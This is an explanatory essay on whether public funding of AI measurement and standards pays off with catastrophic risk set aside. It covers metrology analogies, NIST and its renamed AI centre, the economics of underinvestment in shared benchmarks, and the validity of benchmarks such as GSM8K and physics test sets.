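# AI measurement and standards as a public good when catastrophic risk is set aside

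## What measurement science is and what governments do for AI

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers units such as the kilogram, the reference standards that embody them, and the methods that let measurements made in different places agree. Governments fund national metrology institutes because science, trade and industry all rely on this work and no single user would pay for enough of it. In the United States, the institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST now also works on how to test AI systems, how to report the results, and how organisations should manage the risks of using them.

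One argument for spending public money on AI measurement is that governments should be able to test whether advanced AI could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Would shared AI measurement still be worth paying for if making AI systems do what their developers intend turned out to be an ordinary engineering problem, and if we counted no benefit from preventing catastrophes?

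### From a shop scale to a national standard

A customer buying a kilogram of apples cannot tell by looking whether the grocer's scale is right, and neither can the grocer. An inspector can check it with a test weight of known mass. The mass is known because a laboratory compared the test weight with a more accurate one, which had itself been compared, directly or through another laboratory, with the national standard. *A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact from the NMS* (Qureshi, Olokesusi and King, 2026), a review of the UK's National Measurement System, defines calibration as comparing an instrument with a known reference to determine its accuracy. Traceability is an unbroken chain of such calibrations, from the grocer's scale up to a recognised reference, with the uncertainty stated at each step.

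For more than a century, the top of the chain for mass was a platinum-iridium cylinder in France. Physical objects wear, and nobody can copy one perfectly, so metrologists now define the kilogram through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in physics.

Each comparison in the chain adds some measurement uncertainty, which is a stated range within which the true value is likely to lie. Metrology laboratories therefore aim for a reference at least four times as accurate as the instrument they are checking. Suppose the shop scale is accurate to within 4 grams either way and the inspector's weight to within 1 gram. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total uncertainty is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 grams, which is only 3 per cent wider than the scale's own. If the test weight were no more accurate than the scale, the total would be √(4² + 4²), or about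 5.7 grams, which is 41 per cent wider than the scale's own.

Weighing the apples repeatedly averages out random error, such as that from a draught or a vibrating counter, but it doesn't reveal that a scale always reads 10 grams heavy. Finding that error requires comparing the scale with something more accurate.

The inspector also needs written rules for how far off a shop scale may be, which loads to test it with, and what to do if it fails. Metrologists and standards bodies use the word "standard" for both these rules and the test weight, which causes confusion. A documentary standard is an agreed written specification or procedure, not a physical or data reference such as the test weight.

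The apple buyer pays nothing directly for any of this and could hardly be shut out of it. The system's accuracy is therefore close to a public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which non-payers are hard to exclude. Calibration services are easier to restrict, since a laboratory can refuse to issue a certificate until the customer pays, and UK laboratories sell roughly £250 million of these services a year. But the benefits reach beyond the paying customers. Qureshi and colleagues describe accuracy spreading from the national laboratories through accredited ones to thousands of firms, many of which have never dealt with a national laboratory. A written measurement method spreads even more easily, since any firm can adopt it once it exists.

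Qureshi and colleagues class the testing of a particular product as a private good, though its reliability depends on the public chain of measurement above it. When a factory pays someone to check whether its bolts meet a specification, the factory gets the benefit, and the tester can't spend that time on other work. Qureshi and colleagues work for the National Physical Laboratory, and the government department that funds the measurement system also funded their review. Their estimates of the system's economic returns therefore call for some caution, but the distinction between public and private goods is standard economics.

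The same distinction applies to AI. Any law firm or developer can use a published method for estimating how often a chatbot invents legal citations, while a test of one chatbot on one firm's own files mostly benefits that firm.

### What the national institutes do

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has been the UK's measurement institute since 1900. It maintains the country's primary standards for quantities such as time, length and mass, calibrates other people's instruments against them, and designs instruments where none exist. It also does joint research with companies and trains their staff. Five more specialist laboratories share the national programme, including one that handles chemical and biological measurement and one that keeps the biological reference materials that manufacturers check vaccines against.

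In 1875, seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention, which set up a common system of measurement. Under a 1999 arrangement, national measurement institutes show that their standards are equivalent and recognise one another's calibration certificates, so an exporter whose gauges are traceable to NPL's standards does not have to get them recalibrated in each country where it sells.

NIST does this work for the United States. It offers calibrations and time signals, and it sells reference materials, which are samples with well-characterised properties that a laboratory can use to check its methods. It also accredits laboratories, formally recognising them as competent. Its services extend beyond physical quantities to include the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. NIST is not a regulator, so it can publish a method or a guideline but cannot keep a product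 off the market for ignoring one.

### NIST's work on AI

NIST sorts its AI work into research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and help with putting good practice to use, according to NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency revised in September 2026. (The odd title has a political history, told below.)

Some of the work is guidance on how to evaluate. In November 2026 the agency's AI centre announced a draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for public comment on it. "Uplift" is the difference between what people can do with an AI system's help and what they can do without it. Measuring it requires a comparison group, which many AI evaluations lack.

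That gap is one of many that NIST staff have listed. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. For example, a developer announces that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test recorded how many maths problems it answered correctly. Some reports leave out error bars. Others give a diagnostic tool's accuracy without physicians' accuracy for comparison. Few evaluators check after a product's release whether the test predicted anything about its use. Keller and colleagues say that the centre relies on better methods for its work in cybersecurity and biosecurity, but hardly any of their questions are specific to those fields, and a hospital buying software would want most of them answered too.

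NIST also tests AI models. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's AI centre assesses individual models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download.

NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework first appeared in January 2023. NIST staff also help industry write documentary standards and take part in the international negotiations over them.

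### One centre, three names

Part of this work is done by a centre within NIST that has changed its name twice. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security.

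The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre six tasks. The first was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards. The second was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The third was to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition, and the fourth was to look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. The fifth was to work on evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy. The sixth was to oppose foreign regulation that the government considered unnecessary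 and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The task list only partly supports this reading. Most of it concerns commerce and rivalry, but it also includes the biological and chemical weapons tests, which are the kind of work that people concerned about catastrophe wanted such a centre to do. Still, a government that justifies a measurement centre by its service to industry invites others to judge the centre by that service.

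In a speech at the United Nations on September 22, 2026, President Trump announced that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Friesen (2024) gives its number as 14434 in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer that the agency has since updated. Hendrix (2026) quotes the order's central passage in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* Under that passage, the executive branch is to use the new terms as far as the law permits and "will not acknowledge" the old ones.

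CAISI had the old term, "AI", in its name, and by late November NIST was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other main difference is that they refer to "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory, one of NIST's research divisions. Much of what the centre published before the change still has the older name on it.

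This reference uses "AI" throughout, except in official names and titles. The order did not change the law. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that "super intelligence" for now uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the two terms cover the same systems and nobody has to rewrite older regulations or contracts. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that agencies have taken up the new term unevenly. "Superintelligence" also already had a meaning among AI developers, who typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so it would be a confusing label for simple tools such as invoice-sorting software.

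### What the premise removes and what it leaves

The premise has two parts. The first is easy alignment, the assumption that ordinary engineering is enough to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. This rules out loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends of its own and people cannot stop it, but a person could still use an obedient system to make a nerve agent. The second part therefore excludes the benefit of averting mass-casualty misuse from the calculation. Neither part is a forecast, and someone who thinks both dangers are real can still want to know whether AI measurement would be worth its cost without them, since very large harms multiplied by very uncertain probabilities can outweigh every other figure in a calculation.

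If catastrophic risk is set aside, CAISSI's testing of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon no longer counts as a benefit. Its cybersecurity work counts in part. Preventing an attack that kills thousands is excluded, but finding that a customer-service system leaks account details still counts, because the leak is a product defect. Finding a backdoor in a foreign model that a company was about to install also counts. So does almost all of the work on guidelines, voluntary standards and general evaluation methods.

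Even if alignment is easy, AI systems still need to be measured, because some developers may not do the engineering that alignment requires. Car makers have known for generations how to build sound brakes, and some cars still leave the factory with bad ones. Engineers also need a way to count failures before fixing them, so easy alignment presupposes a good deal of testing. And a system can work as its developer intended but still not meet a buyer's needs. For example, a transcription system that performs as designed on clear speech in a quiet office can garble drug names in a crowded hospital ward.

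With catastrophic risk set aside, the first remaining loss is from unreliable products. The second is from poor purchasing choices. For example, a hospital may compare two diagnostic tools by their published scores and pick the worse one because the developers tested them on different patients. The third is from disputed claims. A vendor may advertise "reasoning" and a customer may find that the product can't do the arithmetic they need, but the two have no agreed method for settling who is right.

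Duplicated testing is the last of these and the easiest to quantify. If forty hospitals each spend $50,000 testing the same tool, they spend $2 million in total, and much of that pays for the same result forty times. Some of the repetition is useful because patients and equipment differ between hospitals. A shared method can save only the work that would have produced the same result at every hospital.

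## Why the market may supply too little shared measurement

If the forty hospitals pooled their money for one careful test of the diagnostic tool, and it cost $400,000, each would pay $10,000 instead of $50,000. But a hospital that didn't contribute could still read the results once somebody published them, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding, and it is one of several reasons a market may produce less shared measurement than its users would together be willing to pay for.

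### High fixed costs and scattered benefits

Swann (2009), in *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement*, a report for the UK's National Measurement Office, argues that the case for public funding is strongest for metrology research, weaker for measuring instruments, and close to nil for everyday measurement. Research costs a great deal before it produces anything, but passing the results to one more user costs little. Instruments also cost money to develop, and each copy then has to be manufactured. Everyday measurement has low fixed costs and mostly benefits whoever is doing it.

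The fixed cost of a research project may be more than any one user would pay, even when users together would gain several times that cost. If one firm does pay, others benefit without paying it anything. Economists call these benefits spillovers, or positive externalities.

Public money should go to projects whose total benefits exceed their cost but whose benefits to any single funder are less than that cost. Swann does not conclude that governments should fund every project with large spillovers. Suppose a project costs $1 million, earns $1.2 million for the firm that undertakes it, and is worth another $10 million to other firms. The firm will go ahead anyway, so a subsidy would change nothing.

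Tassey (2008), an economist at NIST, calls this kind of shared tool "infratechnology." He divides an industrial technology into a generic base of knowledge, the proprietary products that firms sell, and the infratechnology that supports both. Infratechnology includes test methods, engineering data and the technical basis for connecting one product to another. In AI, published research on how to train language models belongs to the generic base, a company's transcription service is a proprietary product, and an agreed way to count that service's errors is infratechnology.

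AI evaluation fits Swann's description fairly well. Recruiting doctors to write and check several hundred diagnostic questions is a fixed cost, and one more person can read the published scores for almost nothing. The beneficiaries are spread across hospitals, law firms, schools and software companies. The fit is looser on fixed costs, many of which recur because testers have to run each new model through the test and tests lose their value as models improve.

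Swann gives two further reasons for public involvement. If a supplier controls the only way to measure a weakness in its product, it has little reason to let customers see the result, so methods need to be open. Measurements used in trade also need to be impartial, which is why governments have controlled weights and measures for centuries.

Lambert (2010), in *Economic Impact of the National Measurement System*, reprinted Swann's summary of this reasoning as the UK government's case in principle. Robertson and Swanepoel (2015), in *The economics of metrology*, relied heavily on Swann to make much the same case for the Australian government. Their agreement therefore adds little independent support, although readers can check the logic themselves.

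### What a shared test could be worth to buyers

Suppose 1,000 companies are each choosing between two AI systems, and the better system is worth $200,000 more to each company. Without any information about the systems, a company has a 50% chance of picking the better one. A good shared test raises that chance to 80%. The expected gain to each company is 30% of $200,000, or $60,000.

Suppose a test costs $5 million and would be worth $60,000 to each of 1,000 companies. No company would buy it alone, even though together they would gain $60 million, twelve times the cost. Just 84 of them would gain enough to cover it.

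The result depends heavily on how much the choice matters. In an early American study, *Economic Analysis of the National Measurement System*, Poulson (1977) compares measuring a steel block with a ruler and with a machinist's caliper. The caliper is more accurate, but someone who only needs a rough width gains nothing from it. If the better AI system were worth only $2,000 more, the shared test would be worth $600 to each company and $600,000 to all of them, far less than it cost.

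The shared test's value also depends on what the companies would have done without it. Suppose each could run its own trial for $20,000 and raise its chance of choosing well to 65%. The shared test would then add 15 percentage points, worth $30,000, and save the $20,000 trial, so its value per company would fall from $60,000 to $50,000. All of these figures assume that the same system is better for everyone. If the companies' needs differ, some will choose the wrong system by following a single ranking.

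The example does not yet prove that the market would fail, because a private tester could charge each company $10,000, collect $10 million and make a large profit. It needs to collect only a twelfth of the $60 million benefit to cover its costs. But the tester would have difficulty keeping the results from companies that have not paid, because customers talk to one another and the developer of the winning system will want to advertise its win.

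That developer might pay for the test, since its share of the 1,000 sales would rise from 500 to 800. But the developer of the worse system has just as strong a motive to pay for a test that makes its own product look good, and buyers would need a way to know which test to believe.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that such doubts can drive good products off the market as well as lead to some bad purchases. A "lemon" is a bad used car, and only the seller knows it is bad. The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Suppose, again for illustration, that a good system is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. Half the systems on sale are good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $60,000. This does not cover the cost of a good system,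 so the sellers of good systems leave. Buyers will then pay at most $20,000, because only bad systems remain. Each lost sale of a good system would have made the buyer and seller $30,000 better off in total.

Lecture notes from MIT pair the lemons result with a well-known reply, the full disclosure principle, which is roughly its opposite. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so. Buyers will then think worse of sellers who stay silent, which gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst, without any government requirement.

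But sellers can prove their quality only if buyers accept some measurement as proof. When developers choose which benchmarks to report, buyers can infer little from the omission of any one. The prospect of voluntary disclosure therefore weakens the case for compulsory disclosure more than the case for shared methods. If a trusted test were available, developers might voluntarily disclose much of what buyers need to know.

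The problem is worse for some products than others. A programmer can try a coding assistant for a month and cancel it, but a hospital may not learn for years that a diagnostic tool has been missing tumours. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, one whose quality buyers cannot readily judge for themselves, so they rely on scores.

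*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label, which was imperfect because a third of the lemons also scored well.

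With three lemons in ten, participants gained the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten decisions when they saw the labels. With six lemons the gain was about 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the labels used better systems but did not use AI more often.

Another group had all the information they needed to identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. If only 58% of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example acted on the shared test, its value would fall from $60 million to about $35 million, still seven times the cost. But the experiment used members of the public playing for small sums, and companies buying expensive systems may behave differently. Erlei and colleagues also held the price fixed and had no real sellers, so they did not test whether good suppliers leave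 the market.

### Agreeing on one method

Even buyers and sellers who are willing to pay for testing may choose different tests. A measurement method is more useful when others use it too, because their scores can be compared. Robertson and Swanepoel point out that any two firms could devise a standard together, but no firm could do this with everyone it trades with. If 20 developers and 50 large buyers settled on a method pair by pair, they would need 1,000 agreements. If they all used one method, each of the 70 organisations would only have to adopt that one.

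Someone has to propose the common method and persuade others that it will last. A public body with nothing to sell is well placed to do this, and it need not cost much, because bringing the parties together is far cheaper than writing and running the tests.

A shared method can also be the wrong one. Once firms have built their products and contracts around it, switching is expensive, and none wants to switch unless the others do. Robertson and Swanepoel list this lock-in among the drawbacks of measurement standards. It is a concern in AI because a method that suits today's chatbots may suit next year's systems badly. This is a reason to agree on things likely to last, such as how to report uncertainty, before agreeing on a particular set of test questions.

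### How far private spending falls short

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the underinvestment argument into equations. Let I be the money invested in a benchmark and B its validity, meaning how much its scores reveal about the quality of the models tested. V(B) is the value of that validity to everyone who relies on the scores, and C(I) is the cost. Society does best by choosing the investment that maximises

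V(B) − C(I).

A private producer collects only part of the value as revenue. That part is its appropriability, α, a number between 0 and 1. The producer therefore maximises

αV(B) − C(I).

Society would keep spending until the last dollar produced a dollar of value, but the producer stops sooner, when the last dollar brings in a dollar of revenue. This result, the paper's Proposition 4, follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so its practical importance depends on how far below. Esposito and Zhang list the size of α among the unanswered questions.

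An example with invented numbers shows why the size matters. Suppose investing $I million produces $20√I million of value. Each extra dollar then adds 10/√I dollars of value, which is less than the one before added. This equals one dollar when I is 100, so the best investment is $100 million. It produces $200 million of value, or $100 million after subtracting the investment.

If α is 0.3, the producer stops investing when 0.3 × 10/√I equals 1, which is at $9 million. The benchmark is then worth $60 million to society, or $51 million after costs. The producer has spent 9% of the ideal amount but achieved 51% of the ideal net value, because the first few million dollars add the most value.

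| Appropriability (α) | Private spending ($m) | Net value to society ($m) | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19 | $10.00 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 51 | $3.33 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 84 | $1.67 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | $1.00 |

The case for public funding therefore depends on what the next dollar would add to what private producers already do. Shared measurement could be very valuable in total and still need little public money. Suppose the producer has spent its $9 million and the government adds the missing $91 million. Value rises from $60 million to $200 million, so the public money produces $140 million, or about $1.54 per dollar. Dividing the whole $200 million by the public budget would give $2.20 per dollar, but that would credit the government with $60 million of value that already existed.

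Public spending can also replace private spending. If the government first put $9 million into the same benchmark, the producer would have no reason to add anything, and taxpayers would have paid for what the market was about to supply. Swann's warning about privately profitable projects applies here too, and it is a reason to fund work that private testers are not doing rather than compete with them.

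The smooth curve in this example may overstate the benefits of small programmes. Swann suggests that the returns to measurement accuracy can follow an S-shape, staying low until accuracy reaches a useful level, then rising rapidly and levelling off. A test that cannot distinguish two systems is of little use to someone choosing between them, even if it is slightly better than last year's. Where returns follow this pattern, a modest budget spread over many tests could achieve very little.

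### Whether government would do better

Underinvestment by the market leaves room for improvement, but a government would not necessarily improve matters. A public dollar might achieve only half as much as a private one, perhaps because the agency hires slowly or picks the wrong tests. If the government still spent $91 million in the earlier example, where the producer has spent $9 million, the benchmark would be worth about $148 million at a total cost of $100 million. The net value would be $48 million, less than the $51 million without government spending.

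A smaller programme would still help. At the same 50% efficiency, the best public contribution is $32 million, which raises net value from $51 million to $59 million. In this model, extra public spending is worthwhile only if a public dollar achieves more than α times what a private dollar does. A public agency therefore has to be more than 30% as efficient as the private producer when α is 0.3, and more than 80% as efficient when α is 0.8.

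NIST has addressed part of this problem by comparing how efficiently public and private organisations would carry out the same infratechnology project. This comparison is more informative than showing that a public project had benefits.

Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, complains that underinvestment is "poorly defined" and seldom measured. He wants policymakers to explain its causes, assess investment trends, and estimate the size of the shortfall before they choose a remedy. For AI evaluation, the causes are reasonably clear, but the size of the shortfall is unclear because α is unknown.

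Tax incentives are a possible alternative to a public laboratory. The American Institute of Physics reported in 1995 that opponents of government technology programmes wanted to rely on them instead. NIST answered that tax incentives get industry to do more of the research it already does, but are less effective at changing which kinds of research it does. That seems right for AI, since a tax credit would reward a developer for privately testing its own product as readily as for developing a method everyone could use.

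Users can also organise themselves. Lighthouses are a textbook public good, yet in Britain ships once paid for them through tolls at the ports. A trade association could similarly charge its members for a shared AI test. In the worked example, an arrangement that raised α from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase net value from $51 million to $84 million, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the ideal without any public money.

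However, a fee can reduce the total value of the results while increasing the producer's share of it. If a $10,000 fee keeps out 200 small companies that would each have gained $6,000 from the results, $1.2 million of benefit is lost and almost nothing is saved.

In reply to the lighthouse argument, Swann says that such clubs work when the beneficiaries are few and know each other, but break down when the beneficiaries are scattered across many industries. In AI, the easiest club to form is therefore the wrong one, because a handful of large developers could agree to fund shared tests far more readily than thousands of hospitals, schools and law firms could. Swann also warns that established firms may use a measurement club to resist new measures on which their competitors would do better.

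In their model, Esposito and Zhang similarly argue that the more depends on a score, the more a firm gains by influencing what the benchmark contains. The firm can do this just by leaving out tasks its AI model does badly, without falsifying anything. The market can therefore produce both too few independent tests and too many flattering ones. A consortium of developers would ease the shortage of independent tests but might add to the flattering ones.

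Public bodies that take private money face the same difficulty. The Institute for Progress, which supported a proposed foundation for NIST, urged Congress to include safeguards against conflicts of interest between the foundation and its donors.

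## What an AI evaluation measures, and how it differs from physical measurement

The 1,000 companies in the earlier example gained $60 million because a shared test raised their chance of choosing the better AI system from 50% to 80%. A test that measured the wrong thing could leave that chance at 50%, even if it cost little and the tester was impartial. The economic case therefore depends on whether an evaluation gives its users accurate information about the systems they are choosing between.

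### A kilogram and a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One of the best known is GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems that need only basic arithmetic. A model gives a short answer to each problem, and its score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the key.

| Step | Weighing apples | Scoring a model on GSM8K |
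|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mass | Mathematical reasoning, or only success on problems like these |
| Unit | Kilogram | Percentage of questions answered correctly |
| Reference | Test weight, traceable to the national standard | Answer key written by people |
| Instrument | Shop scale | The questions, the instructions to the model, and the software that runs and scores it |
| Calibration | Comparing the scale with the test weight | No agreed equivalent |
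| Uncertainty | Stated for each comparison in the chain | Often missing |

Everyone who weighs apples wants to measure the same quantity. But some people who run GSM8K want to know how well a model solves school maths problems, while others want to know how well it reasons, and both groups use the same percentage as their answer.

AI evaluations also differ from physical measurements in their units. Any one-kilogram weight can replace any other, and two of them balance a two-kilogram weight. Some benchmark questions are much harder than others, so they are not interchangeable, and a rise from 50% to 60% may take less improvement than a rise from 85% to 95%. A model that scores 80% is also not twice as good at reasoning as one that scores 40%.

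AI evaluation most clearly lacks calibration. An inspector can check a scale with a known mass, but nobody has a model of known reasoning ability with which to check a benchmark. A public laboratory could still publish a downloadable model with its established score, and any tester who got a different score would know that something was wrong with their set-up. Unlike the platinum-iridium kilogram, the model could be copied exactly. Testers could use it to detect badly worded instructions or a faulty scoring program, but not to determine whether the questions measure reasoning.

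Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were also "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026.

### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives four reasons why AI is harder to measure than length or temperature. Its attributes, such as capability, fairness and robustness, overlap and lack settled definitions. The systems change as developers retrain them. Evaluators must infer most attributes from indirect signs, such as answers to test questions. A system that performs well in one setting may also do badly in another.

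Perrier proposes a theory that would take standardisation from metrology and draw on psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits such as intelligence and personality, for attributes that nobody can observe directly. Metrology would suit a system's hardware, and psychometrics would suit behaviour such as deception.

The representational theory of measurement explains when numbers can represent relations between things. A scale can represent "at least as capable as" only if, whenever model A is at least as capable as model B, and B is at least as capable as model C, A is also at least as capable as C.

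That condition can fail. Suppose three models take three tests. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on the first test; B, C, A on the second; and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No single number for each model can reproduce all three of these comparisons. An evaluator can still average the scores, but the winner may depend on how much weight each test gets, and the right weights depend on what the buyer needs.

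Perrier's paper outlines what such a theory would have to contain but does not yet supply a scale for any capability.

### From a claimed ability to real use

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. Its creators said it probes "informal reasoning ability" and that its problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A wrong answer could therefore come from a failure of either. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem by how much of each skill it requires.

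The questions in an evaluation are a sample of all the problems that could test the same ability. For GSM8K, writers composed new problems from varied starting points, which helps make the sample representative. Reusing an existing exam can be riskier. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

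The scoring rule makes the score depend on skills other than reasoning. A model that reasons correctly but makes a multiplication error gets the same zero as one that misunderstood the problem. The creators gave their own model a calculator, and a laboratory that leaves it out will get a different score even if the model reasons equally well. Bean and colleagues suggest having models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then calculates.

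The last step is to infer from the score how a model will perform in real use. Models did much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but they want a clearer argument for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. An insurer hoping to automate claims processing would need a further argument, because real claims come with missing documents and contradictory dates, while a word problem supplies everything needed to solve it.

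Evaluators can check part of this argument with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Convergent validity means that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Discriminant validity means that those scores should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. This second criterion is hard to meet if newer models are better at everything, because a maths test will then also predict translation scores.

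### What 445 benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues also examined how benchmark authors deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles presented between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

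| Feature of the benchmark article | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares the test with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely agree on.

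These figures cover only what authors reported, and a test can be valid even if nobody has argued for it. A benchmark that asks models to write database queries needs little argument for its validity if the buyer wants a model for that task. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly rough. On 46 articles that were reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out everything after 2024 and may miss benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. Still, it is easy to see whether an article contains any statistical test, and five out of six did not.

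Some tests use real work. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, with a paid professional's. Fable 5, an Anthropic model since replaced, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best system had managed 2.5% when the benchmark was released.

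### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. Each has an answer that is simple to check and hard to guess, and a typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access.

At first the evaluators marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

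If the answer key had contained three such errors, a flawless system would have scored 94% and Astra 92%, and readers would have blamed the systems for the key's mistakes. The metrologists' four-to-one rule for references, applied loosely to a system that gets one problem in 50 wrong, allows one wrong answer in 200 in the key. The best systems have become hard to test partly because few people can write keys that reliable.

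Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key will also miss any mistake that the expert and the system share, because the system's answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks it. Some of the physicists had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The score also depends on the tools the evaluators provide. Astra solved 46 problems without web access. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, solved 26 without the web and only 21 with it, largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. They are also careful about inferring how the systems would perform in real use, and point out that physicists must also decide which calculations are worth doing.

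*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that with this kind of marking, a correct final number does not prove that the argument behind it was sound. Its creators plan to add problems from new research, recheck the reference solutions at each update, and keep records of every version. Such records provide limited traceability, since a reader can find out which answer key was used for a given score.

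Evaluators sometimes use human performance as the reference, but people vary too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, much as a bathroom scale that always reads 10% heavy still gives the right percentage change in weight. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

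### Designing a test around its use

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces NIST AI 200-2, a draft of August 2026, as a method for building customised assessments. The draft begins with what an organisation wants to know. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs.

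*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages. In "articulate and organize", for example, a hospital considering transcription software might decide to find out whether it gets drug names right on a crowded ward. In "define and construct", the hospital would settle what counts as an error and prepare recordings. In "apply and measure", it would run the software. In "synthesize and interrogate", it would work out what the results mean for the purchase, including what it did not test. In the draft's vocabulary, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

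Marks, a risk consultant, approves of having no standard list of tests. One reason is Goodhart's law, which the draft discusses: a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A hospital that only has to show a pass mark may never check whether the test resembled conditions on its wards.

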